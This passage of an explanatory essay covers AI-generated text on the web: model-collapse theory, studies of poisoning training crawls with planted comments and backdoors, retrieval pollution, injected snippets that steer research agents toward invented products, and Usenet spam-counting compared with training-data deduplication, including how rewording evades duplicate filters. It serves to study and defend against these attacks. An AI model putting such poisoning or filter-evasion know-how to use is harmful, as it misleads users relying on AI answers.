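*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) considers a training set that grows without limit while a fixed share p of it is synthetic. The ordinary sources of error shrink towards zero, but an extra term remains, roughly p² × D, where D measures how far the synthetic source departs from the truth. Beyond some point, larger datasets therefore stop helping, even when p is only 1%. Giving synthetic examples less weight does not remove this term unless their share of the total goes to zero.

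Because the formula squares p, small shares of AI-generated text do much less harm than large ones. At p = 1% the floor is 0.0001 × D, and at the 24% that Visokay and colleagues measured it is 0.058 × D, almost 600 times higher. The floor also depends on D, which Dohmatob and colleagues hold constant as the data grow. Newer models write better text than older ones, so D should fall for new web pages, but the poor output of 2023 stays in the archive.

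*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) varies the share of model-generated data. In each round, a share α of the new data comes from the previous model and the rest from the real world, and the learner cannot tell which is which. The paper first examines the simplest task, estimating an average by giving every example equal weight. When α is at most one half, the error after t rounds is proportional to 1/t, the same rate as with entirely human data, though the error may be several times larger. Above one half, the error falls more slowly, as 1/t^(2(1−α)). At α = 75%, halving the error takes four times as many rounds instead of twice as many.

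Classification has the same turning point but a worse outcome. If a rare case is missing from the first round, the first model has to guess its label and may guess wrong. Later examples of the case then carry a mix of correct labels from the real world and wrong labels from the model. A learner that fits the majority corrects itself only if the correct labels catch up, and when α is above one half they may never do so. The proof treats the running difference between correct and wrong labels as a random walk that drifts the wrong way. The chance that it stays on the wrong side for good is 2α − 1, or one in five at α = 60%. In that case the model repeats the mistake however much data it receives.

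Since α describes each new batch of data, the figures for new pages fit it better than the 24% for the whole crawl. Those figures run from 35% to 50%, just below the turning point. But the theory assumes that all synthetic data come from the learner's own predecessor, whereas the web contains text from many models with different mistakes. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies such a network of models. In its analysis, a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, provided that the other model learns only from stable sources. Collapse spreads from models that have no stable source to the models that train on their output.

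Amin and colleagues also proved that the damage isn't inherent in the data, because other learning algorithms keep improving at any contamination level below 100%. One such algorithm compares each new label with the previous model's prediction. Where the two differ, the label must have come from the real world, and the algorithm uses those cases to correct the model. This requires knowing exactly which model produced the synthetic data, and the analysis excludes computing costs, so the result shows that recovery is possible but doesn't provide a practical method for training a web-scale model.

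### What the dispute is about

Researchers disagree about collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, the disappearance of rare cases and the appearance of invented ones. In one example they give, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had not happened, because the error had stopped rising.

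Schaeffer and colleagues then asked which results assume conditions like those of real pretraining, where datasets grow, filtering improves and developers keep old data. They concluded that error will not explode, that models will lose some rare material, though nobody knows how much, and that extra data may become less valuable. In the simplest version of Shumailov's setting, the number of rounds before everything collapses to a single output is proportional to the size of the dataset times its variety. With about a quadrillion tokens (word fragments) of public text, developers could train trillions of successive models before total collapse, but rare material would disappear much sooner. Two of the paper's four authors had also worked on the accumulation experiments, so they were partly defending their own results. Their central point still holds, since developers do keep their old data.

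*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) criticizes their focus on average error, because a developer trains one sequence of models, not thousands whose results could be averaged. It argues that under repeated replacement, that one sequence is certain to lose all its variety eventually. Tests of a single round of pretraining have been more encouraging. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), mixing in human text rephrased by a model sped up learning, but textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch often made results worse. In Dohmatob's terms, the rephrased text has a smaller D, since its content still comes from people. Much of the AI-edited text on the web may be closer to the rephrased kind, but none of the prevalence studies measured this.

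The evidence supports a modest worry. With a quarter of the web written by AI, the next generation of models will still be useful, but each new crawl will be less useful for training than one of the same size from 2021. The loss is mainly on subjects that few people write about.

### What curation changes

The theory papers mostly describe a learner that trains on whatever data it receives. Developers choose their data, but none of the filters in the open Dolma 3 pipeline tests for AI authorship, so there is no particular reason to expect them to remove fluent AI text.

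Adding a detector would help, though less than its advertised accuracy suggests. At the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured, deleting every English-only page that the open version of Pangram flags would remove 72% of the AI pages and 4.5% of the human ones. The AI share of those pages would fall from 33% to about 12.5%, and Dohmatob's floor, which depends on the square of that share, would fall about sevenfold. On pages that mix English with another language, the detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of pages from before 2022, so a developer would delete more than a quarter of the human writing there. In other languages, it would miss most AI text.

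Taking more pages from well-connected domains, as Common Crawl already does, also lowers the share of AI text. But the poorly connected domains, where AI text is most common, also hold much of the unusual material. Visokay and colleagues list the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, an Elks Lodge in Florida and a Zurich city council among these domains. A developer who drops them to avoid AI text loses the rare cases that model collapse threatens.

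### Text planted on purpose

Most AI text reaches the web because someone wanted cheap content. A smaller and more dangerous part could come from data poisoning, in which someone plants text so that models trained on it behave as the planter wants. Someone who plants a comment on a web page has to hope that it gets through the crawl and the filters, and Graf and colleagues estimated how often it would. They worked on stored copies of pages and posted nothing to real sites. The estimate multiplies three numbers:

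- 0.034, the share of 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl that had a comment system;
- 0.719, the share of planted comments that survived when software stripped the page down to plain text;
- 0.055, the share of the resulting pages that then passed every filter.

About 5.5% of pages passed all the filters, since 28.8% passed the rule-based filters, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter. Deduplication removed none of the planted pages. Multiplying 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 gives 0.0013, so about 0.13% of attempts, or one in 740, would succeed. For comparison, 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3.

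Graf and colleagues took their target of 250 documents from Alexandra Souly and colleagues, who found in 2025 that about that many were enough to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off), whatever the size of the model or its training set. At 0.0013 documents per attempt, reaching the target would take roughly 190,000 attempts. That is about 35 times the number of newsgroups that Canter and Siegel's script posted to in 1994 (about 5,500), and Graf and colleagues consider it within reach of automated posting.

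The figure is rough and could be too high or too low. It includes pages with no comment system, which an attacker would skip, so the number of comments needed is much lower. But the team could not see the spam protection that runs on a site's own servers, and an attacker can't know which pages the next crawl will collect. Commercial developers may also filter more strictly than Dolma 3 does.

For an attack to work, planted text must also change the model trained on it. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing a small share of planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the planted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The largest model did so 52.5% of the time without planted comments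 in its training text, 63.7% when they made up 0.001% of the text, and 71.5% when they made up 0.1%.

Instruction tuning, the later stage that trains a model on examples of helpful answers, removed most of this bias, and it removed more from larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift. The 1.3-billion-parameter model kept under 15%, which left it 2.6 points above a clean model. If the trend continues, models hundreds of times larger would show little of the bias, but nobody has checked. A preference between two brands may also be easier to train away than a backdoor, which ordinary examples never trigger.

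The 250-document finding applies to backdoors, and the comments in this experiment contained none, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 comments would shift a model's opinions. Even the lowest rate, in the largest model, amounts to roughly 10,000 short comments.

Some kinds of curation weakened the planted text. Many developers have a model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, it removed planted nonsense and repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the planted opinions remained, because a faithful rewrite keeps a page's claims. They suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive crawls to see which passages visitors have added. The first measure would have removed all the comments in this test, but it would also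 remove genuine discussion, the part of the web most like Usenet. Groups that train models in less widely used languages face a greater risk, because less planted text is enough to make up a noticeable share of their data.

### Crawls from before 2022

Developers can draw on a large store of text from before AI-generated text became common, a defence Usenet lacked because its articles expired. The 30 Common Crawl snapshots that Visokay and colleagues used as their control cover 2019 to 2021. They hold tens of billions of captures with enough text to use, though many are repeat visits to the same pages. The commercial detector flagged almost none of the pages it checked from these snapshots. It may have missed some text from the weaker models of those years, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, but few people were publishing text generated by them.

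Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading AI companies have already collected such data, so they need no special effort to set a reserve aside. Theoretical results also support giving these data extra weight. Amin and colleagues show that when all later data come from models, a learner that uses only the first round has an error of E, while one that averages all the rounds has an error of 1.645 E. They prove that giving the first round extra weight also beats equal weighting for some mixtures with a little human data in each round. Old snapshots also can't contain anything planted after they were taken.

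Crawls from before 2022 are free of AI text, but they contain the link farms, scraped copies and comment spam of their day, so they still need the ordinary filters.

The reserve also goes out of date. All these proofs assume that what the model learns stays the same from round to round, but the world changes. A model trained only on the reserve would have no information about the war in Ukraine after February 2022, software released since then, or ChatGPT. The reserve can anchor a model's grasp of language and settled knowledge, but its share of any up-to-date training set will shrink as new pages accumulate. For recent events, developers have to use the mixed crawls or let the model look things up when someone asks.

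## AI-generated text in search and retrieval

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a page's claims within a day of publication. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, posted an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at competitive hot-dog eating. He based the ranking on a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app, the AI summaries above Google's search results and ChatGPT were all repeating the claim, he wrote in an article that the Namibian Sun reprinted as *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes*. Anthropic's Claude did not accept the claim.

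### From a published page to an answer

A page goes through four steps on the way to a chatbot's answer:

1. Indexing. A search engine's crawler fetches the page, and the engine adds it to its index, the store of pages it can search.
2. Ranking. When a question comes in, the engine scores the indexed pages by how well they match it.
3. Selection. The engine passes the highest-ranked pages, often about ten, to the language model. Some systems pass the full text and others only the snippet, the line or two that appears under each search result.
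4. Answering. The model writes an answer from what it received and cites some of the pages.

None of these steps involves training, so a planted page can work immediately, whereas the comments that Graf and colleagues studied could have no effect until a new model was trained. A page that ranks well can make up a tenth of what the model reads before it answers, or nearly all of it if nobody else has written on the subject, as was true of the subject Germain chose.

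Operators can also repair the damage quickly. Google and ChatGPT later stopped crediting Germain, according to Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. Training data is harder to fix. DFRLab, a disinformation research group, found text from a Russian propaganda network in Common Crawl and warned in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that once a model has learned such text, only full retraining will remove it.

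### When synthetic pages crowd the results

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) tested how accumulating AI-written pages affect a retrieval system. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset of search questions, and fetched ten web pages for each with Google. Then they added synthetic pages one at a time, up to twenty per question. At each stage a ranker chose the top ten pages, GPT-5-nano (a small, cheap OpenAI model) answered from them, and a more capable model checked the answer.

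They tried two kinds of synthetic page. To imitate a content farm, they had GPT-5-nano combine some of the original web pages into an article and include those pages' distinctive keywords. To imitate sabotage, they had a model draft clickbait without seeing the web pages and then replace true details with plausible false ones.

They also compared two rankers. BM25, a standard keyword method, scores a page higher the more often it contains the question's words, with extra weight for rare words. GPT-5-nano ranked the pages by their meaning.

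| Synthetic pages added | Share of all pages | Ranker | Share of top ten | Share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | BM25 | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| None | 0% | GPT-5-nano | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 10 content-farm articles | 50% | BM25 | 68% | 77% | 69.1% |
| 10 content-farm articles | 50% | GPT-5-nano | 76% | 79% | 70.9% |
| 20 content-farm articles | 67% | BM25 | 81% | 87% | 67.7% |
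| 20 content-farm articles | 67% | GPT-5-nano | 80% | 82% | 70.2% |
| 10 false pages | 50% | BM25 | 24% | 0.1% | 66.8% |
| 10 false pages | 50% | GPT-5-nano | 0.01% | 0% | 69.0% |
| 20 false pages | 67% | BM25 | 19% | 0.5% | 65.6% |
| 20 false pages | 67% | GPT-5-nano | 0.1% | 0% | 67.9% |

BM25 and GPT-5-nano both put more content-farm articles in the top ten than random ranking would have. When five articles were mixed with ten web pages, the articles took an average of 43% of the top ten under BM25 and 45% under GPT-5-nano, compared with 33% under random ranking. The gap was widest with ten articles, which took 68% under BM25 and 76% under GPT-5-nano, compared with 50% under random ranking. With twenty articles, the articles took about 80% under both rankers, compared with 67% under random ranking.

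The answers stayed just as accurate because the articles were better than the web pages they came from. The checking model rated 67% of the articles as agreeing with the known answer, compared with 52% of the web pages. An article that pools several pages is more likely to include the right answer than any one of them, but it contains no new reporting or first-hand experience. Several articles can also copy the same mistake from one web page, and the answering model then receives sources that seem to agree.

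Yu and colleagues inferred the loss of source variety from the synthetic share rather than measuring it directly, which is reasonable here because every article reworked the same ten pages. The loss is probably smaller on the real web, where many models and writers produce AI text, although Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written websites resemble one another more than other websites do.

The false pages did much worse. Under BM25, they took 19% to 24% of the top ten places, but the answering model hardly ever cited them. The drop in accuracy under BM25, from 68.2% to 65.6%, is not much bigger than the noise in the experiment, though Yu and colleagues treat it as a sign of real harm. Under the GPT-5-nano ranker, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 66.6% with five false pages per question, even though almost none of them had reached the top ten.

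The experiment does not show that model-based rankers can spot falsehoods. The generator wrote the false pages without access to the web pages or their keywords, so GPT-5-nano may have ranked them low because they matched the questions poorly. The experiment also did not include more dangerous pages that combine good sources into a useful article but change one fact.

The experiment was artificial in other ways. Few real questions attract twenty articles written specially to answer them. The same small model wrote the pages, ranked them and used them to answer the questions, so it may have favoured its own style. The web pages came from a current Google search and may already have contained AI text, so the true starting share may have been above 0%. The finding that synthetic pages can crowd out their sources without hurting accuracy is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

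### Why rankers may favour AI text

Keywords explain at least part of BM25's preference in that experiment, since the AI text was generated to include them. In 2024 Sunhao Dai and colleagues reported a different effect in neural retrievers, which match passages to questions by meaning. These systems ranked AI-written passages above human passages with the same meaning, an effect the researchers named source bias. Other researchers suggested that retrievers favor text with low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict each next word. AI text tends to have low perplexity.

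Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the effect and then looked for its origin. Earlier studies had tested only finished retrievers, and all the retrievers that Xion and Nejdl retested had been trained on MS MARCO's examples of relevant passages, so they also tested versions from before that stage. On a set of scientific claims, one retriever, Contriever, initially scored human passages about 22% higher than AI rewrites for the top position. After training on MS MARCO, it scored the AI rewrites about 29% higher. Before this training, another retriever strongly favoured AI text on the scientific claims and human text on general questions.

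*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a larger test of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text on all 14 datasets, while the others gave mixed results. Those five had a modest preference. On average, AI passages took about 55% of their top five places, with higher places counting for more, compared with 50% in an even split.

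Huang and colleagues trace this to the training examples. The passages that people marked as relevant in MS MARCO are smoother than the rest and contain slightly rarer words, so a retriever trained to find relevant passages also learns to favor that style. AI rewrites differ from human text in the same two ways.

Smoothness alone explains little, though. Its correlation with a passage's score was only about 0.02 to 0.03, and Xion and Nejdl found that it matched relevance barely better than chance. The evidence that training causes the bias toward AI-generated text is much stronger than the evidence for any particular feature of style. Developers can change the training, and Huang and colleagues reduced the bias by choosing irrelevant training examples that resembled the relevant ones in style. Search companies do not publish their rankers, so outsiders can't check whether the big engines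 have the same bias.

### Product recommendations in discussion threads

A marketer can try to influence a chatbot's answers by commenting on a page the chatbot already reads, without having to outrank other sites. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech, in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches for one question and write a report with citations. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook, where users write the content. The agents often retrieved the same few pages for different questions. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

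The team's software sat between the agent and the search engine and added about 13 words to the snippet whenever a chosen page came up, so the team posted nothing on the real web. In one test the team added praise for Sol Azteca, an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin, and the agent described it as "highly recommended" in its report, alongside real restaurants.

In runs where the search returned an altered page, 38% to 51% of reports named the planted product when one page was altered, depending on the system, and 42% to 62% did when three were. Over all runs, including those where the search returned no altered page, the ranges were 22% to 37% with one altered page and 33% to 46% with three. Huxiu's *互联网上AI 垃圾越多，真人越值钱* (2026), a widely read Chinese article on AI junk, merged the first two ranges into one of 38% to 62%.

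The 13-word advertisement took up about half of a snippet of about 25 words. To test whether a longer page would dilute it, the team put a 130-word version at the end of full Reddit threads. This version made up at most 4% of the text that the agents retrieved, but the product still appeared in 30% to 53% of the reports for which an agent had retrieved the thread.

The subject mattered more than the length. With one altered snippet, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of the exposed reports, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. One of the systems recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports on 460 questions about dietary supplements and similar drugs.

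Results may differ for today's commercial products. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The team could not alter what commercial agents retrieve without planting text on the real web, so it only counted their citations. Google's deep-research agent took 12.1% of its citations from sites with user-written content, and OpenAI's took 0.4%. Zhang and colleagues also did not test how long a planted comment would last before moderators removed it.

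Blocking those sites stopped the attack. By the team's own measure, one system's average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the score captures what is lost, since it mostly reflects how well the model writes. For example, someone who wants to know how hard it is to cancel an internet contract may learn more from angry customers than from the company's website.

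Marketers are already trying this on real sites. In late May 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that companies selling these products had been spamming the forum so that chatbots would pick up their posts. Reddit is attractive because it is one of the sources chatbots cite most, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026).

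Otterly.AI, which sells tools for AI-search marketing, reported in *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) that it set up four Reddit communities and faked the activity in them for 60 days. The 240 posts collected 474 citations in AI answers. Reddit then removed all four communities for content manipulation, and the citations disappeared too. The firm had an incentive to advertise a success, which makes its account of the failure more believable. The removal also shows that a platform can undo this kind of planting in a single step once it notices.

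### State-linked sites and the audits

Some governments want to influence political answers in the same way. The best-studied case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It had over 190 sites when a French government agency exposed it in February 2024, and it published over 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a technical report on a language model whose developers filtered the network out of their training data. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, concluded that the network worked by targeting the data chatbots retrieve "rather than by targeting human readers", as Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported.

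Researchers disagree about how well this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false claims in 34% of responses, debunked them in 48% and declined to answer in 18%, according to Ridl, a site that analyses Russian affairs. Of the 450 responses, 56 linked to the network's sites.

A month later, researchers from the universities of Manchester and Bern put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each one to get 416 answers. They reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that only 5% of the answers supported the false claims and 8% linked to the network. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

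The two audits' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. NewsGuard found links to the network in 12% of answers, and the university team found them in 8%. All 34 of the university team's links came from ten narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered, so the rate for those questions was about 11%. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced no links. The audits therefore differ mostly in which questions they asked and what they counted as repeating a claim.

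The university team blames "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have written little, rather than deliberate manipulation. But the two explanations are compatible. A network that publishes millions of articles on claims nobody else covers will fill these voids whether or not anyone planned it, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting them on purpose. The evidence suggests that the danger is concentrated in narrow questions, though it doesn't settle what the network intended.

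The largest audit had similar results. Greene and Shapiro (2026) summarise it in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* They generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports on Ukraine, then collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions drawn from propaganda agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

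In another 2026 test, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

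Low rates still leave some bad answers. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the press-freedom group RSF found chatbots serving content from sanctioned Russian state outlets. The reassuring results also concern a war that thousands of journalists cover, so a planted article competes with many reliable ones. One about a new supplement or a local restaurant would have much less competition, which may be why the Cornell Tech attack did so much better.

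### Damage that readers cannot see

Usenet readers saw spam themselves and complained about it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recommendation sees one answer and perhaps a few links, but not the pages the model retrieved.

The Cornell Tech team found that attacked reports resembled clean reports on the same questions more closely than clean reports on neighbouring questions resembled one another. A user would have little to notice, only one extra name on a sensible list of restaurants. Huxiu reports that an account on Reddit's skincare forums answered questions about other products by steering the conversation to one brand. Anyone who opened the account's profile could see the pattern, but a program that collects the threads separately gets what look like several independent recommendations.

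The moderators of r/biohackers noticed because they and their members still read the forum. Such monitoring costs chatbot companies nothing, but it covers only places where people still gather, and it doesn't stop honest content-farm articles from crowding out their own sources. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the answers stayed as accurate as before, so users would have had no grounds for complaint, and an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the change.

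To catch it, the operator would have to count how many of the top ten pages are based on separate original sources. This matters in the long run because people often write original pages to attract readers. If search systems send those readers to summaries instead, fewer people may write the pages that the next summaries depend on.

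## Counting copies and detecting AI text

Usenet's volunteers also decided what to remove by counting, but they counted copies of a message. Most followed the rule in *Current Usenet spam thresholds and guidelines* (Skirvin and Lewis, 1998) that what mattered was "how many times it was said and not what was said". They treated advertisements and appeals for good causes the same way, whether or not the messages were on topic.

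The rule needed a definition of a copy. Skirvin and Lewis counted articles as copies if they were "substantively identical", meaning similar enough to carry the same message. They gave five examples:

- articles that match byte for byte;
- articles that match except for small changes to suit each newsgroup;
- articles that advertise the same service;
- articles that contain nothing but the same signature;
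- articles that quote different people's posts but otherwise match.

A program can check the first example, but a person has to read two differently worded advertisements to see that they sell the same service. So although the rule ignored whether a message was good or bad, applying it still required someone to understand the message.

### The Breidbart Index

Seth Breidbart's index measures how widely someone has spread a message. It adds up the square roots of the number of newsgroups each copy went to. Two copies, one sent to 9 groups and one to 16, have a Breidbart Index (BI) of √9 + √16 = 3 + 4 = 7.

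Volunteers could cancel the copies once the BI reached 20 within 45 days. Twenty separate copies posted to one newsgroup each would reach that threshold. A single article would have to list 400 newsgroups (√400 = 20), more than Usenet's software allowed, so no single article could count as spam.

With the square root, a crossposted article counts for less than separate copies sent to the same newsgroups, because servers store a crossposted article only once. Beginners also tended to crosspost too widely by mistake, while someone who sent hundreds of separate copies had usually written or bought a program to do it. The square root is a compromise between counting only copies, which would have let people crosspost without limit, and counting every newsgroup, which would have removed any reason to crosspost.

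Some people thought it too lenient. The experimental BI2 adds the number of newsgroups to the sum of the square roots, then halves the total. For the copies to 9 and 16 groups, that gives (3 + 4 + 9 + 16) / 2 = 16. A single article crossposted to 35 groups scores 20.5 and breaks the limit. Four ways of reaching 100 newsgroups show the difference:

| How the poster reaches 100 newsgroups | BI | BI2 |
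|---|---|---|
| 100 copies to 1 group each | 100 | 100 |
| 10 copies to 10 groups each | 31.6 | 65.8 |
| 4 copies to 25 groups each | 20 | 60 |
| 1 copy to all 100 | 10 | 55 |

Another variant, the Skirvin-Breidbart Index (SBI), counts the groups that replies will go to, if the author has specified them, instead of the groups the article was posted to. If the author of the 16-group article sends replies to only four groups, the total falls from 16 to 10. This rewards people who announce something widely but keep the discussion in one place. The Dutch nl.* hierarchy used the SBI, while the German de.* hierarchy kept the original index but set the limit at 5 within seven days. Elsewhere, the standard limit was 20.

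It took a few years to settle on that limit. *Legislative Relief* (Vixie, 1995), a message to network operators, quoted the rules of the time, which allowed cancellation after 20 copies, recently reduced from 25, or after five copies with a BI above 30. Someone could then send five copies to 36 groups each, for a BI of exactly 30, without breaking either limit. With a single BI limit of 20, five copies to 16 groups each were enough to break it. Canter and Siegel's green card advertisement, posted as about 5,500 separate copies, had a BI of about 5,500. If they had crossposted it in batches of 25 groups, its BI would still have been about 1,100.

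### Why administrators accepted it

Nobody could force a rule on Usenet's servers, so anyone who deleted other people's articles needed thousands of administrators to tolerate it. *Cancel Messages* (Skirvin, 1999) reported that administrators generally accepted third-party cancellation if it didn't depend on an article's content, but that any new criterion for it caused fierce argument. In December 1994, a straw poll in the newsgroups about network abuse found up to 90% support for cancelling even copies that the poster had adapted to each group. Regular readers of those groups probably disliked spam more than most users did.

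A count was more practical than a judgement of quality because anyone could check it. An administrator who doubted that an article had gone to 300 groups could search their own server. They did not have to share the canceller's politics or taste, or trust the canceller to apply them fairly. Skirvin also reported that the best guess at the time was that American law allowed cancelling by quantity but not by content, although no court had tested either.

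The usual moral defence was that spam is like noise. Skirvin wrote that stopping someone from shouting through a megaphone at night is not censorship. The comparison works well for servers, which had to store every copy, and for people who followed many newsgroups. It works less well for someone who read one group and saw the message once. That reader was harmed by hundreds of different advertisers each posting one copy, and the rule applied only to those who also posted widely elsewhere.

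Skirvin worried that each new reason for cancelling articles would make the next one easier to accept. People who cancelled articles for their content met strong resistance. After Congress passed the Communications Decency Act in 1996, an anonymous Netcom customer known as Ellisd began cancelling everything in the alt.sex.* groups as indecent. Netcom closed the account within hours, and other users stopped the forged cancels within days. Users also tracked down several people who had cancelled articles quoting Church of Scientology scriptures, and those people lost their accounts.

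The neutral rule had its own drawbacks. It made no exception for accidents, such as a faulty newsreader that sent the same article 20 times, and it did not cover most off-topic advertising.

### How spammers avoided the count

People can use any published limit to work out how much they can get away with. Cancelmoose, the anonymous volunteer who ran the first major cancelling operation, refused to name a firm number, expecting spammers to post one copy fewer. Skirvin and Lewis recommended crossposting to no more than ten groups, at most once every two weeks. An advertiser following that advice would post at most four articles in any 45 days, for a BI of about 12.6, and could continue indefinitely within the rules.

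Once volunteers had noticed a campaign, it was harder for the poster to avoid the limit by spreading copies over time. If the articles of the past 45 days had passed the limit, volunteers could cancel every further copy until the poster made a clear effort to stop, which included promising in an administrators' newsgroup to stop. According to the Jargon File's entry on the *Breidbart Index*, the count could also add up copies from different authors. That dealt with "MAKE MONEY FAST", a scheme that thousands of people had each posted a few times. It had passed the limit years earlier, so volunteers cancelled it on sight.

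Changing the text worked better, because the counting programs could not recognise "substantively identical" messages. Chris Siebenmann, who helped run a Usenet server at the University of Toronto, described one such program in *A FAQ on our Likely new Usenet spam notices*. The program computed each article's MD5 checksum, a short string that normally changes completely if even one character of the text changes. It added up the SBI for each checksum and refused further copies once the total reached 20.

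The server already rejected articles that scored more than about 8.87, the SBI of an article crossposted to 14 groups with replies going to all of them. Two articles together could score at most 17.7, so a spammer needed at least three to reach the limit. The software found 120 or more new cases a day. But because it matched only identical text, it counted each slight variation of an advertisement separately.

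Spammers exploited this weakness. In 2002 a network engineer asked why so many Usenet advertisements ended in nonsense such as "Some forks fear, excuse, and taste." Bellovin (2002), in *Reducing Usenet Bandwidth*, replied that if each copy had different nonsense, it would look like a different post and nobody would cancel it. Administrators called the trick hashbusting. *Cleanfeed*, Jeremy Nixon's spam filter for Usenet servers, had an option to counter it. According to its manual, the option removed spaces and punctuation and converted letters to lowercase before computing the checksum. This catches copies that differ in spacing or capitals, but whole sentences of nonsense would still change the checksum. By default, the checksum test also skipped anything that looked like a reply, because checking replies slowed the server down. This left a hole in the filter, according to the manual.

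In December 2006 a poster calling themselves Big-8 CEO (2006) crossposted a copy of Usenet's spam rules, *Current Usenet spam thresholds and guidelines*, to five newsgroups with many of the words swapped for others, apparently at random. "Spam" became "coffee" in one place and "coke" in another, and the Breidbart Index became the Muldoon Index. Anyone who knew the original could recognise it from the layout and the worked examples, which still gave 7 and 16, but a checksum would not have matched the two versions.

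### Deduplicating training data

Developers also count copies when they deduplicate training sets, because repeated text wastes computing power and a model is more likely to memorise it. Many look for near-duplicates as well as exact copies, a check that would have defeated Usenet's simpler hashbusters.

A common method, MinHash, works as follows:

1. Cut each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words.
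2. Define the similarity of two documents, s, as the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs that appear in either.
3. To avoid comparing billions of documents pair by pair, use a hash function to turn each run into a number, and keep only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals s.
4. Repeat with many hash functions and treat two documents as duplicates when enough of the numbers match.

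A typical setup uses 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight, and two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any group. For documents with similarity s, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is 92% at a similarity of 0.8 and 21% at 0.6.

If a spammer changes one word in 50, the copies have a similarity of about 0.82, and the method catches about 96% of such pairs. Changing one word in 20 lowers the similarity to 0.6, because each changed word alters five of the five-word runs being compared. Changing one in ten lowers it to a third, and the method catches only about 0.2% of pairs. Versions that a language model writes from scratch are even less similar. Two separately written reviews of the same restaurant might share 5% of their five-word runs, and the chance of a match would be less than one in a billion.

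When Graf and colleagues planted comments on stored web pages, deduplication had no effect on how many survived, because the filter compared whole documents and the comments averaged only 37.5 words. Two unrelated 800-word pages with the same comment of that length would share only about 2% of their five-word runs, too few for the filter to treat the pages as duplicates.

Comparing paragraphs instead, as Shaoul and Westbury did with Usenet text, would catch repeated comments. It would probably also have caught the text that Graf and colleagues planted in their models' training data, because they used only 40 handwritten question-and-answer pairs for each test. At the lowest rate of planted text in their largest model, each pair would have appeared roughly 250 times. An attacker could have used a language model to word every comment differently, but Graf and colleagues did not test whether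 varied comments shift a model's opinions as much as repeated ones.

Developers can also try to count messages by meaning, using the kind of numerical representations that retrieval systems use to match passages to questions. This is closer to what "substantively identical" meant, and it would group a thousand rewordings of one advertisement, but also a thousand honest reviews by people who liked the same restaurant. Usenet's volunteers could usually tell these cases apart because the copies advertised the same service and often came from one account. A crawl records a page's address but seldom includes reliable information about who wrote it.

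### How detectors work

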